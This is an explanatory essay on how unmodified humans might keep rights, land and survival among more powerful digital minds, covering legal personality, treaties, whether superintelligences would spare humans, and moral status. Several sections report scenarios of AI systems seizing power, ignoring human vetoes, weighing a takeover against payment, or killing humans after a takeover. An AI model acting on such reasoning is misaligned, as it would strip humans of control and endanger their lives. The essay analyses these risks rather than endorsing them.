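New Zealand has reserved seats in Parliament for the Māori since 1867. It gave them four, although their share of the population would have entitled them to about 14. The number stayed at four for more than a century, and an ordinary majority in Parliament could still abolish the seats. The United States Senate offers better protection. California has about 67 times as many people as Wyoming, but each has two senators, and under the Constitution no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. A chamber reserved for humans would need a similar clause.

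Giving each lineage one vote keeps humans in control for longest, but it seems the least fair option. Two copies that separated 500 years ago may have less in common than two human cousins, yet they would share one vote with billions of other copies. The rule also gives little guidance on artificial minds that are not copies of anyone, so a company could make a million slightly different ones and claim that each is a separate lineage.

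Limits on copying would let every mind keep an equal vote. Enforcing them would require knowing what runs on private computers, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that could look at everything, report only crimes and then erase its memory of the rest. They also think the law might restrict the political power of illegal copies, so that nobody gains by making them. That would punish minds who had no choice about how they were created, but without such a restriction, people might win elections by making illegal copies.

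Separate jurisdictions avoid most of these problems because neither group votes in the other's elections. For instance, humans might govern the Earth and digital minds might govern everything beyond it. Humans would fully control the Earth but have no control over the much larger economy beyond it, so they would stay independent only as long as something stopped the digital minds from using their strength against them.

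### Whose law would it be?

All of these rules assume that human law still applies to the more powerful minds. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in *From Slaves to Synths?*, thinks this might stop being true. Licences, fines and liability work because a state can compel obedience, and a superintelligence might predict and block any attempt to compel it.

*Legal personality* is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. States grant it to companies because it is useful, for example to let them own property and answer for their debts, and to humans because they matter in their own right. Chesterman argues that states could already make AI systems legal persons, but don't have to and at present shouldn't, because firms might use an artificial person with no assets to escape liability.

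He lists four options for more advanced systems. States could reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions, ban self-aware or self-replicating machines, let machines act for humans but never in their own name, or coordinate evolving standards through an international charter. The first three need a state that can still enforce its decisions. The charter could in principle become an agreement between humans and other minds, if those minds wanted one.

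Two of his examples look different with humans as the weaker party. New York courts refused to recognise chimpanzees as legal persons, reasoning that rights presuppose duties within a social contract. Critics replied that infants have rights but no such duties. Future minds might decide that unmodified humans were too slow to perform the duties of their society, and humans would then depend on judges accepting the critics' argument. New Zealand has made the Whanganui River a legal person, with human guardians who speak for it. Humans with such guardians could have strong legal protection without making any decisions themselves.

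Chesterman says that the category of legal persons grows slowly but rarely shrinks. One exception came in 1935, when Germany passed a law stripping its Jewish population of citizenship.

### Coexistence without domination

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman discusses how humans and machine minds might live together without either side dominating or exploiting the other. He and Bostrom have also written tentative propositions that would restrict both sides. Under these propositions, humans should not make a mind work without its consent if it is able to consent, and should compensate early AI systems for restrictions that public safety required. Digital minds should accept limits on reproduction, since otherwise neither equal votes nor a basic income could survive. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against creating minds whose preferences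 conflict strongly with those of the existing population.

They think humans would also need an unusually stable peace, for much the same reason that Caplan doubted humans could keep their property among fast minds. If wars and revolutions happened about once every 200 years and then sped up 1,000 times, one would happen every 73 days, and someone who lived to 80 would have to survive 400 of them. Physical fighting, such as seizing farmland, could not speed up that much, but a change of government might.

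The philosopher Will MacAskill, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recommends making superintelligent systems very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and building institutions that let humans and AI systems make credible contracts. The first two work together because a risk-averse system would accept a smaller payment instead of gambling on a takeover. For example, a system might have a 10 percent chance of seizing all the world's wealth and a 90 percent chance of ending up with nothing. If it cares only about its average gain, humans would have to offer it more than 10 percent of that wealth to make peace more attractive. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of its wealth, anything above 1 percent is enough, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1.

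The share humans would have to offer rises with the chance of success. At a 90 percent chance, they would have to offer even the cautious system 81 percent of everything. So humans would do best to make such a deal early, and they would need some reason to think that much stronger successors would keep it.

### Promises to weaker peoples

Treaties and self-governing territories show how promises like this have worked among humans.

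In 1794 the United States signed the Treaty of Canandaigua with the Haudenosaunee, or Six Nations. It promised them goods worth $4,500 a year and said it would never claim their land. The government still sends cloth every year. But in the 1960s it built the Kinzua Dam to protect Pittsburgh and other places downstream from floods, and the reservoir covered about 10,000 acres that the treaty had guaranteed to the Seneca. The Seneca sued and lost because the courts held that Congress could override the treaty. The United States has kept the promise that costs it almost nothing, but it broke the promise about land when it wanted the land and its own courts had the power to decide the dispute.

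Hong Kong once had an economy that China, its stronger partner, needed. In 1984 China agreed with Britain that the territory would keep its own laws and courts for 50 years after its return in 1997. At the handover Hong Kong's economy was about 18 percent of the size of mainland China's, and by 2020 it was about 2 percent. That year Beijing imposed a national security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature, and in 2021 it cut the directly elected seats from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90. Britain calls this a breach of the agreement, which China denies. Beijing had other reasons to act, especially the huge protests of 2019, so Hong Kong's relative economic decline can't explain everything. But the case fits the view that people's rights weaken as they become less needed, and the British guarantee did little to prevent this.

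The Åland Islands have done better. About 30,000 mostly Swedish-speaking people live there, and in the early 1920s most of them wanted to belong to Sweden. The League of Nations gave the islands to Finland on condition that Finland protected their language, land and self-government. The League dissolved in 1946, but the arrangement is still in force. Finland's parliament can't change the autonomy law unless Åland's parliament agrees, and outsiders generally need permission to buy land. The islands also benefit from Sweden's interest in them and from how little Finland gives up by letting half a percent of its population govern itself.

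Humans could try to copy most of this, including the veto and the restrictions on buying land. It would be harder to find an equivalent of Sweden, a power strong enough to matter to the other future minds and with its own reasons to care about humans. A singleton would by definition have no rivals, so humans living under one would have to rely on a veto in its constitution, which would protect them only as long as the singleton obeyed it.

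## Would stronger minds choose to keep humans?

Suppose the minds in charge ignored any human veto, and humans had no army, no work to withhold and nobody to appeal to. Unmodified humans would then survive only if stronger minds chose to keep them, whether or not those minds had a duty to do so.

### Why being useless might help

Having no use sounds dangerous, but Nesov (2025), in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, argues that it could protect humans. His reasoning goes like this:

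1. Humans treat animals badly when they get something out of it. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of producing food. Superintelligent machines would have nothing to extract from humans, and so no reason of that kind to keep them in bad conditions.
2. Keeping humans would be cheap. Minds that advanced would be short of matter and energy, but not of technology or good management. They could run whatever they set aside for humans extremely well at almost no extra cost.
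3. Slight regard would therefore be enough. Most people wouldn't want an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it was safe and cost next to nothing.

Humans would then live well on a tiny share of the available resources and never get more. Nesov sees this as a great loss, because without more resources no human could ever grow to the level of the strongest minds. The loss would be smaller for unmodified humans, who have already chosen not to grow in that way.

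They have more reason to worry about his definition of "the future of humanity". He uses the phrase for everything that develops out of present human civilisation, and he says that in the distant future this might not include any biological humans. His forecast could therefore come true even if no unmodified humans were alive.

In a reply to a reader, Nesov guessed a 20 percent chance of extinction, a 2 percent chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe, and perhaps a 1 percent chance of futures that go against what people would want in other ways. That leaves about 77 percent for comfortable disempowerment.

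### What it would cost to keep the Earth

Advanced minds might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a *Dyson sphere*. To keep the Earth alive, they would have to leave a gap for it. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with its own radius r, and the Sun's output spreads over a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance d, so

Earth's share of sunlight = πr² / 4πd²

The Earth has a radius of 6,400 km and is 150 million km from the Sun, so it receives about 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Human bodies need far less. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky puts a human body's power at 100 watts, so 8 billion people run on 800 gigawatts, about 1 part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Even if crops store only 1 percent of the light that falls on them, feeding everyone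 would take about 1 part in 2,000 of that sunlight.

The sunlight figure assumes that the minds want the Sun to keep shining. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, which could be used to build computers. For the sake of the Earth, a mind that wanted to take the Sun apart would have to provide artificial light or leave the Sun whole and give up nearly all the material nearby. But Nesov puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, and if each has 100 billion stars, the Sun is one star in 400 billion billion.

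Stronger minds might have to give up more to keep humans in the early years than later. In a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano writes that fast industrial growth would probably wreck the human habitat long before anyone finished a Dyson sphere. For example, factories spreading across the planet could make it too hot to live on. To avoid this, the minds would have to build more slowly or more carefully at first. Christiano guesses that this would delay them by more like a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and that it would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

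The universe is expanding, so more galaxies move out of reach during any delay. Nesov estimates that one galaxy is lost for every few years of delay. At one galaxy every three years, a one-month delay would lose a thirty-sixth of a galaxy out of 4 billion, or about 1 part in 140 billion.

That calculation is for a mind that doesn't mind waiting. For an impatient one, the cost is roughly

cost of delay = discount rate × length of delay

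where the discount rate is how much less the mind values something for each year it has to wait.

| Discount rate per year | Cost of a one-month delay |
|---|---|
| 0% (only lost galaxies count) | 1 part in 140 billion |
| 0.01% | 1 part in 120,000 |
| 1% | 1 part in 1,200 |
| 5% | 1 part in 240 |

An annual discount rate of 5 percent would be ordinary for a human investor. A mind with that rate would lose as much from a one-month delay as from leaving nine million Earth-sized gaps in its Dyson sphere. The usual calculation, which counts only lost sunlight, may therefore leave out most of what the mind would lose by keeping humans.

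Rivalry can also make stronger minds less likely to keep humans. Christiano notes that going a couple of days faster hardly helps a society of minds as a whole, but it can help one of them take a much larger share from the others. He thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

Nesov accepts that a superintelligence willing to devote few resources to humanity could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He says this would kill everyone now living, although by his definition the future of humanity would go on.

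### Why a small cost still needs a motive

Yudkowsky's essay argues that the solar system's large size is not enough to keep humans safe. In his example, the French billionaire Bernard Arnault has $170 billion, and one part in 2.2 billion of that is $77. Arnault won't send you $77, even though he would never notice it was gone. He could spend it on an expensive cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

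A superintelligence might in theory be content with a small part of the sunlight and leave the rest. Yudkowsky doubts that developers would stop at such an AI. He argues that if a company's AI escaped into the woods and lived off a one-kilowatt solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

Readers of the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, which is about 0.06 percent of his fortune and more than a million times the share in question. Others replied that he gives to causes he has chosen, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that these don't include giving money to you. Another reader thought the analogy should be about letting someone keep what they already have, since humans would not be asking for a gift. That seems easier to grant, but the United States flooded the Seneca's land when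 they were asking only to keep it.

Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and the first might find it easier to kill them than to watch them forever. Carl Shulman replied in the same discussion that assigning several superintelligent police officers to each human would take few resources compared with keeping that human alive. If he is right, a superintelligence could safely leave humans alive, though it would supervise them more closely than any police state has.

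None of this settles whether the minds would care. Greenblatt is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but agrees with him that humans would die if the minds in control had no motive at all to keep them. *Losing the Future*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more generally that the main reason to expect a feature of life to exist in the distant future is that something wants it to be there.

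### Values learned from humans

The most promising reason newer minds might keep humans is that they might have picked up some human values. Today's AI systems learn from human writing, much of which is about people caring for one another. Christiano adds that humans care slightly about a huge range of things, including the environment, fictional characters, and gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on any of these. If the newer minds had preferences as messy as ours, it would be surprising if none of those preferences concerned humans.

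*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same website, replies that regard is not a single quantity. Suppose a superintelligence learned to want "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Its other preferences would also interfere with its regard for humans. Many conservationists would happily remove malaria mosquitoes from nature, and a mind that liked humans might likewise want to change some things about humans.

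This objection is strong against artificial minds but weaker against emulations and enhanced descendants. An emulation of a nurse would remember caring for patients and would know what they meant by freedom, unless someone had edited her. Most writers on preservation ignore such minds and assume the most powerful minds will have no human past.

### Curiosity and history

Chakrabarti (2025) wrote an open letter asking future AI systems to spare humanity, hoping it would end up in their training data. One of the many reasons he gives is that humans are a real example of an advanced biological species produced by evolution, so data about us could be useful if an AI ever met another one.

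*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page from the book's website, argues that a superintelligence may not be curious in the way people are, and that if it were, it could build more interesting minds to study. The page adds that research needs far fewer than 8 billion subjects. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a future AI telling humans that it preferred to simulate them, with the simulation reset to 1999 so that advanced AI could not contaminate the results.

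An interest in history would be no safer, because historians can work from records. Dodos are extinct, but scientists can still study the head and foot of one that Oxford has kept for more than 300 years. The book's website describes a scenario in which an AI keeps digital records of humans and eventually sells a copy to aliens, who run the people in a kind of zoo. Its authors call this the most plausible story they know in which humans go on living after superintelligence. The people in the zoo would be software, so even this story has no unmodified humans in it.

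### Gratitude

The newer minds might treat humans as parents, but they are unlikely to develop this behavior the way humans did. *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, from the same website, points out that almost all mammals and birds look after their young, but the young look after their parents in only a few species. Humans do it partly because grandparents helped raise children and passed on knowledge, so families that cared for their grandparents did better.

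An AI with a distorted kind of gratitude could be worse for humans than one with none. The page suggests that it might keep people alive against their will, or stop them from having children and make the last generation comfortable. In the second case, people might have few complaints, but unmodified humans would be extinct within about a century.

Gratitude may also weaken over time. In the imagined speech by a future AI, each earlier model wants an Earth of its own too, and the AI is more impressed by whoever invented fire and language than by the people who built computers. Humans owe their existence to *Homo erectus*, or something close to it, but few people feel personally grateful to it.

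### Showing that one can be trusted

A mind might spare humans to make a good impression. Chakrabarti argues that it may meet aliens or rival AI systems that want to know how it treats those in its power. It may also create distant agents that it can't fully control, because no signal travels faster than light. If it spares its makers, it helps establish a norm that its own creations might follow.

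This motive has one great advantage, which is that almost any belief in its favour is enough. Suppose that sparing humans costs a billionth of everything, and that being trusted would be worth 1 percent. Then

required chance that it makes the difference = 0.000000001 / 0.01 = 1 in 10 million

A stronger mind might keep humans because there is a tiny chance that somebody out there would want them kept. But there is also a tiny chance that somebody would object to them. The decision depends on the difference between these chances, which nobody knows how to estimate. Killing humans may also be weak evidence of how a mind treats its equals, just as people don't distrust a business partner for poisoning rats. And if advanced minds can inspect each other's code, they may not need to judge each other by past behavior.

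On the other hand, the motive could easily last for thousands of years. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so no mind on Earth, however clever, could rule out neighbours on the far side within 5,000 years.

### How much regard is enough?

One reader of Nesov's essay called the outcome he describes a "very fragile equilibrium". Minds that valued humans a little less would let them die out, while minds that valued them a little more would take their opinions seriously and share power. Comfortable disempowerment requires a degree of concern between these two, so its fragility depends on how wide that range is.

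Greenblatt roughly estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of all resources, that keeping people alive in shelters would take less than that, and that keeping them only as emulations might take about a trillionth. Suppose also that a group given 1 percent of all resources would have real power. The 1 percent is a guess, but the table would look much the same with a different figure.

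| Share the minds would give up for humans | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Less than a trillionth | Extinction |
| A trillionth to a billionth | Emulations of people, or some people in shelters |
| A billionth to 1 percent | Humans live on the Earth but have little say |
| More than 1 percent | Humans share power |

The third row covers a factor of 10 million, so the situation is hardly fragile for patient minds, but it could be for impatient ones. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the month's delay alone reduces the value by 1 part in 240. The band would then run from about 0.4 percent to 1 percent, which would make the situation fragile.

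Someone who wants human minds to go on in any form might call the second row a success, but the only unmodified humans left would be the people in shelters.

Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep humans at about 85 percent. If they did, he gives a 20 percent chance that it wouldn't be enough, because of impatience, a race between rivals, or neglect. That leaves about a 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that they would have such a motive and it would be enough. After adding deaths from the takeover itself, he estimates that if AI systems with badly wrong aims seized power, humanity would have a 25 percent chance of extinction and about half of all living people would die. A reader who followed the same reasoning gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AI would care even a little.

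Greenblatt's estimates are personal guesses and cover only the first 300 years. He also doesn't count people who agree to become emulations as dead, so the chance that unmodified humans survive must be lower than his figures imply.

### Would the regard last?

For humans to last 5,000 years, the minds' regard for them has to stay inside the band the whole time. Suppose the minds start in the middle, willing to give up about 3 parts in a million for humans, and each century this amount either doubles or halves with equal chances. It would take 12 more halvings than doublings to fall below a billionth, which has about a 9 percent chance of happening at some point in 50 centuries.

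If the minds think 1,000 times faster than humans and change their views correspondingly faster, they go through a century of experience in about five weeks. The 5,000 years would then contain 50,000 doublings or halvings, and the chance rises to about 96 percent. A fall below the line might last only a few weeks, but people could die in that time, and later generosity wouldn't help them.

Nesov avoids this by assuming that the minds are competent and coordinated enough to stop their values from drifting, even in their distant descendants. This assumption is reasonable, since a mind that wants something today has reason to make sure its successors want it too. He also thinks the first human-level AI systems might refuse to build superintelligence until they knew how to make it safe for themselves, which would make the final rulers more likely to inherit those systems' values. A reader thought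 this refusal unlikely and expected such systems to speed up the development of superintelligence.

Making the minds' values permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent. If the minds had settled on a version of humanity without teenagers or religion, humans would be stuck with it. Competition could also eliminate generous minds even if none of them changed its views, as in Bostrom's argument about governments.

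### How humans keep other species

Humans could already wipe out most large animals, but have chosen to keep many of them. They spend more than $100 billion a year on conservation, or roughly 0.1 percent of what the world produces. That is a million times the share Greenblatt thinks would be needed to preserve the Earth. About 17 percent of the world's land has some kind of legal protection.

Wild mammals now make up only about 4 percent of the total weight of all mammals, and humans and their livestock account for the rest. Part of the reason is that conservation is expensive when people want the same land. Nesov thinks it is too pessimistic to expect a superintelligence to treat humans as humans have treated wild animals, because keeping humans would take so little of its resources.

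But low cost hasn't always been enough. The vaquita, a small porpoise in the Gulf of California, drowns in nets set for a valuable fish. Mexico has banned the nets, and saving the vaquita would cost very little relative to a national budget, yet only about ten are left. Greenblatt worries about this sort of neglect, where something is a very low priority and nobody gets round to doing it properly, although he thinks advanced AI systems might be better at such things than human organisations are.

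Being useful to humans has had mixed effects on animals' numbers. American horses, Hanson's example, became much rarer once people stopped needing them for work, but their number has roughly doubled since 1960, mostly because people enjoy riding them. Bison fell from tens of millions to fewer than 1,000 in the 1880s. There are now several hundred thousand, but most are livestock on private ranches.

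People also choose which parts of nature to save. An international campaign has cut human cases of Guinea worm disease from about 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024, and few people will regret the worm's extinction. In the Galápagos, hunters killed about 150,000 goats to protect the giant tortoises, so the goats would have been better off if people had been indifferent to nature.

The terms of protection can also change. Park staff killed the last of Yellowstone's original wolves in 1926, when they considered wolves pests. In 1995 the government brought in new wolves from Canada, partly because the elk had become too numerous. The keepers of a human reserve might similarly decide how many humans there should be, or which human customs to get rid of.

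In 1987 biologists caught the last wild California condors, which left 27 birds, all in captivity. There are now more than 500, and over half live in the wild. This is one of the great successes of conservation, but for years zookeepers decided which condors would breed and with whom. They also treated the birds for parasites, and biologists think this wiped out a species of louse that lived only on condors.

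## Would more capable minds count for more morally?

The biologists who treated the condors for parasites presumably thought that a condor matters more than a louse. Future minds might likewise think that they matter more than humans. If they were right, they might be able to take humans' land or lives without doing anything wrong.

### Thresholds and grades

On a *threshold view* of moral status, every being above a certain level of ability counts equally, however far above that level it is. Voting works this way in most countries, where citizens get one vote at 18 and don't get another for becoming wiser. On a *graded view*, moral status keeps rising with ability.

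Few people take a graded view of humans. Some people reason much better than others, but hardly anyone thinks this makes it worse to kill them. The philosopher Allen Buchanan explains this with a threshold, a view that Agar (2012) sets out in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* before arguing against it. A person, in this debate, is a being that can act on reasons, hold others to account and answer to them in turn. On his view, every being that can do this well enough has the same moral status. Making such a being more intelligent would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". If Buchanan is right, a posthuman could be a million times more capable than a human and still have the same moral status.

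Agar's answer uses Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Above a *strong threshold*, no improvement in ability affects moral status. Above a *weak threshold*, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones could. Language schools use weak thresholds when they sort students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two intermediate students may differ a good deal in their Spanish, but one who improves enough moves up to the advanced class.

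| View | Dog | Average human | Human genius | Mind far beyond any human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong threshold | Lower | Full | Full | Full |
| Weak threshold | Lower | Equal to the genius | Equal to the average human | Possibly higher |
| Graded | Lower | Higher | Higher still | Much higher |

A strong and a weak threshold imply the same moral status for every living human, so human equality isn't evidence for one over the other. Buchanan needs another reason to think that moral status stops rising.

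His reason is that only accountability matters, so any being that has it belongs to the same class. The philosopher David DeGrazia thinks accountability comes in degrees. A well-trained dog has a little of it, because its owner can expect it not to bite friends of the family. DeGrazia imagines genetically enhanced people in 2145 who are always impartial when they should be, almost never suffer from weakness of will, and judge as well under stress as at leisure. To them, humans would look like haphazard moral agents. He thinks they would be about as justified in ranking themselves above humans as humans are in ranking themselves above animals.

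Buchanan replies that such people would be more admirable than us without having a higher moral status, and that even the cleverest dogs can't be accountable for reasons. That seems right about dogs, which can learn not to bite but can't ask why they shouldn't or complain that the rule is unfair. Humans could do both with the people of 2145. However, they might not fully understand the answer, and the less they understand, the weaker Buchanan's reply becomes. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further than DeGrazia, arguing that philosophers who give persons a special status above animals are committed to giving radically enhanced persons an even higher status.

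### Degrees of inviolability

Most people also believe that humans are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice one for the greater benefit of others. It is hard to see how any being could be more protected. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, replies that hardly anyone believes humans are literally inviolable. Most people would accept killing one innocent person if nothing else could stop the murder of a very large number.

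McMahan also thinks absolute bans are mistaken, because they depend on trivial differences. If torture is always wrong, preventing a catastrophe could never justify even the mildest act that counts as torture, but it might justify an act that is very slightly less painful and falls just outside the definition.

Moral protection against being killed comes in degrees. Suppose, for illustration, that killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 others. A being of higher status might be one that may be killed only if that saves at least a million humans. This shows that the idea of a higher status makes sense, but not that any being would have it.

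McMahan then considers *supra-persons*, whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He defines them by their abilities and leaves their moral status open. Most people think that humans with severe cognitive disabilities have the same moral status as other humans. If supra-persons also have that status, then they are the moral equals of severely disabled humans, even though the gap in ability between these two groups is more than twice as large as the gap between ordinary humans and the highest animals. It is then difficult to explain animals' lower status by their lesser abilities.

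Full moral status might belong only to members of the human species, but McMahan points out that many people accept the use of human embryos, so species membership can't be all that matters to them. Supra-persons might also differ enough from us to form a new species with its own claim to a higher status. Oderberg argues in *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?* (2014) that a superhuman species with bodies is metaphysically impossible, so no technology could create one. In that case, our enhanced descendants would just be humans with unusual abilities. But this argument would not apply to emulations or artificial minds without bodies.

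DeGrazia is inclined to give up levels of moral status. Every being that can feel would count, and differences in treatment would depend on what each has to lose. In a case philosophers often discuss, four people and a dog are in a lifeboat, and all will drown unless one goes overboard. On DeGrazia's view, the people may throw out the dog because it would lose less by dying. A posthuman would not have higher moral status than a human, but a posthuman with 10,000 happy years ahead would have more to lose than a human with 40, so it could be permissible to sacrifice the human.

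### Agar's case for a higher status

Buchanan also objects that nobody can say what a higher moral status would depend on. Agar thinks we should expect this, because if the status depends on a way of reasoning, anyone who really understood that way of reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already have the status. Similarly, he argues, someone who really understands the proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a famous result about the limits of arithmetic, can reproduce its main steps.

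His argument that higher statuses probably exist goes roughly like this:

1. On questions we can't judge, we should defer to sincere minds that reason better than we do. Agar believes that 0.999 recurring equals 1 because mathematicians say so, though it still seems absurd to him.
2. Practical reasoning has no upper limit. A speaker could in principle know all there is to know of English, but there is always more mathematics to learn, and reasoning is more like mathematics.
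3. The range we know already contains three levels of moral status: rocks, which count for nothing, animals that can feel, and persons.
4. So better reasoners would probably find at least one more level somewhere in the unlimited range above us.

Agar considers this argument stronger than the one for intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, which starts from a single planet. But three levels are still very few, and rocks are a doubtful example because they have no interests. A bigger problem is that the step from rocks to beings that feel adds a new kind of capacity, and Buchanan would say the same about the step to accountable beings. If the pattern continued, the next level would require another new kind of capacity, and a mind that reasoned as humans do, only much better, would not reach it.

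The comparison with mathematicians also has a weakness. Mathematicians gain nothing from 0.999 recurring being equal to 1, and they can show a doubter why it is. If x is 0.999..., then 10x is 9.999..., and subtracting x leaves 9x = 9, so x is 1. Minds that claimed a higher status would gain a great deal from it and, on Agar's account, could not fully explain to humans why they deserved it. Many slave owners sincerely believed they were superior, and they were usually better educated than the people they enslaved, but neither fact was a good reason to defer to them.

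### The harm of being outranked

Agar calls beings with a higher moral status than persons *post-persons*, and thinks it would be wrong to create them even if they behaved perfectly. He assumes an orderly transition, after which post-persons treat humans exactly as humans deserve, but he worries about what that treatment would be.

At present it can be right to sacrifice people in a *supreme emergency*. Agar's example is a few nuclear plant workers who have to die to stop a reactor from destroying a town. Researchers may not run lethal experiments on people, even for great benefits, but they do run them on monkeys to benefit humans. Agar calls cases like the monkey experiments *supreme opportunities*. If post-persons stood above humans as humans stand above monkeys, they might be entitled to experiment on humans, who would make good subjects because they were close relatives of post-persons.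 Such opportunities would come up far more often than emergencies.

This depends on why such experiments on people are wrong now. They may be wrong because people can reason and answer for what they do, which would still be true if post-persons existed. Or they may be wrong because people have the highest moral status of anyone involved, in which case the reason would no longer apply once post-persons had a higher status. Agar prefers the second explanation, because people are willing to feed carrots to rabbits and use monkeys in research on human diseases. But carrots feel nothing and monkeys can't give or refuse consent, so the first explanation fits both cases equally well.

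Experiments that benefit animals count against Agar's view. If rank alone gave protection, dogs should be safe from experiments meant mainly to help other dogs. But in the 1920s, British researchers infected dogs with distemper to develop a vaccine for dogs, and most people would judge this very differently from infecting humans to develop a vaccine for humans. So humans' protection seems to come at least partly from what they are like, and the existence of post-persons would not change that.

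Agar also expects humans to get little in return for their sacrifices. Researchers use monkeys to develop treatments for Parkinson's disease, but no doctor would put a monkey ahead of a human on the waiting list. He compares the danger to climate change, where a moderate chance of a very bad outcome is enough reason to act. He argues that nobody has a duty to create post-persons, so the safe course is not to create them.

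Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons may be possible but does not accept that creating them would be wrong. Monkeys are worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat humans. The fair comparison is with a world where people treat animals only in justified ways, which might include compensating them. Suppose post-persons used one human in 1,000 in fatal experiments, and the resulting medicine gave all the others ten extra years. Someone with 40 years left would lose 0.04 years on average and gain almost ten. Nearly everyone would benefit, though nothing could compensate those who died.

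Douglas adds that the value of post-persons' lives could outweigh even uncompensated harm. He imagines a god-like observer in a world with every present-day animal except humans. Creating humans would make the other animals worse off, but it wouldn't obviously be wrong. And if post-persons began as ordinary people, enhancement would benefit them by making it harder to justify sacrificing them, though people who refused enhancement wouldn't get that benefit.

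These arguments are about whether to create post-persons. Once post-persons exist, Agar's argument gives humans grounds to blame their ancestors for that choice, but it doesn't protect the humans living then.

*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a milder loss that matters more for standing. Most people think societies may govern themselves through institutions too complex for children and some adults with cognitive disabilities to take part in. Minds capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might claim the same right and leave humans outside the main political system. But children's exclusion ends when they grow up, and some countries have reversed voting bans on disabled adults. Spain restored the vote to about 100,000 of them in 2018, and Germany's constitutional court ruled against a similar exclusion in 2019.

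### Equal status and unequal claims

Humans could lose nearly everything even if no mind had higher moral status than they do. Shulman and Bostrom argue that super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims to resources because they would gain more from them. A digital mind might gain more because it fits more experience into a day, feels stronger pleasures, or costs less to run. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar problem in 1974 with his "utility monster", which enjoys everything so much that maximising happiness means sacrificing everyone else to it.

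A difference in living costs is enough to create the gap, even without exotic pleasures. In the translator example, an emulation eventually cost $1.25 a day to run, while a human needed $10. Someone who wanted to support as many good lives as possible could support eight emulations for the cost of supporting one human, even if each emulation counted no more than a human.

Suppose 100 units of energy have to be divided between one human and one digital mind that gets ten times as much welfare from any given amount. Their moral status is equal, so a unit of welfare counts the same whoever has it. If h is the human's energy and d the digital mind's, then

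total welfare with constant returns = h + 10d

total welfare with diminishing returns = √h + 10√d

The square roots mean that each extra unit of energy adds less than the one before.

| Energy for human / digital mind | Total, constant returns | Total, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 50 / 50 | 550 | 77.8 |
| 10 / 90 | 910 | 98.0 |
| 1 / 99 | 991 | 100.5 |
| 0 / 100 | 1,000 | 100.0 |

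With constant returns, the total is highest when the human gets nothing. With diminishing returns, the human should get about 1 unit, and giving her 10 would lower the total by only about 2.5 percent. The general rule for the square-root case is

best share for the human = 1 / (1 + k²)

where k is how many times more welfare the digital mind gets. If k were 1,000, the human's best share would be about a millionth.

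But a human can't live on an arbitrarily small share. If she needs more than about 4 of the 100 units to stay alive, the total is highest when she gets nothing and dies. Copying the digital mind shrinks her share further, because every new copy gets the full benefit of its first unit. With a million copies, each ten times as efficient as the human, the total is highest when she gets about 1 part in 100 million.

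The calculation assumes that resources should go wherever they produce the most welfare. People who believe in property rights or equal shares can reject this assumption without denying that super-beneficiaries are possible. A court doesn't take away someone's house because another person would enjoy it more. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent, which would give up almost no total welfare. In an economy 10,000 times the size of today's, the human share would equal the world's entire current output.

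### What experts forecast in 2025

*Futures with Digital Minds* surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, which it defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. It told them to consider only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people from AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 academics from fields such as philosophy and cognitive science, and 4 people who said they had no specific expertise. They gave both probabilities and reasons.

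The median respondent thought it 90 percent likely that digital minds are possible in principle. The median estimate of the chance that someone would create one was 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100.

Respondents answered most of the questions about what would happen next on the assumption that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median forecast was that, within five years, digital minds together would have the welfare capacity of a billion humans. Welfare capacity is how well or badly lives can go, so a large total could mean enormous happiness or suffering. Respondents disagreed about which was more likely but leaned slightly towards happiness.

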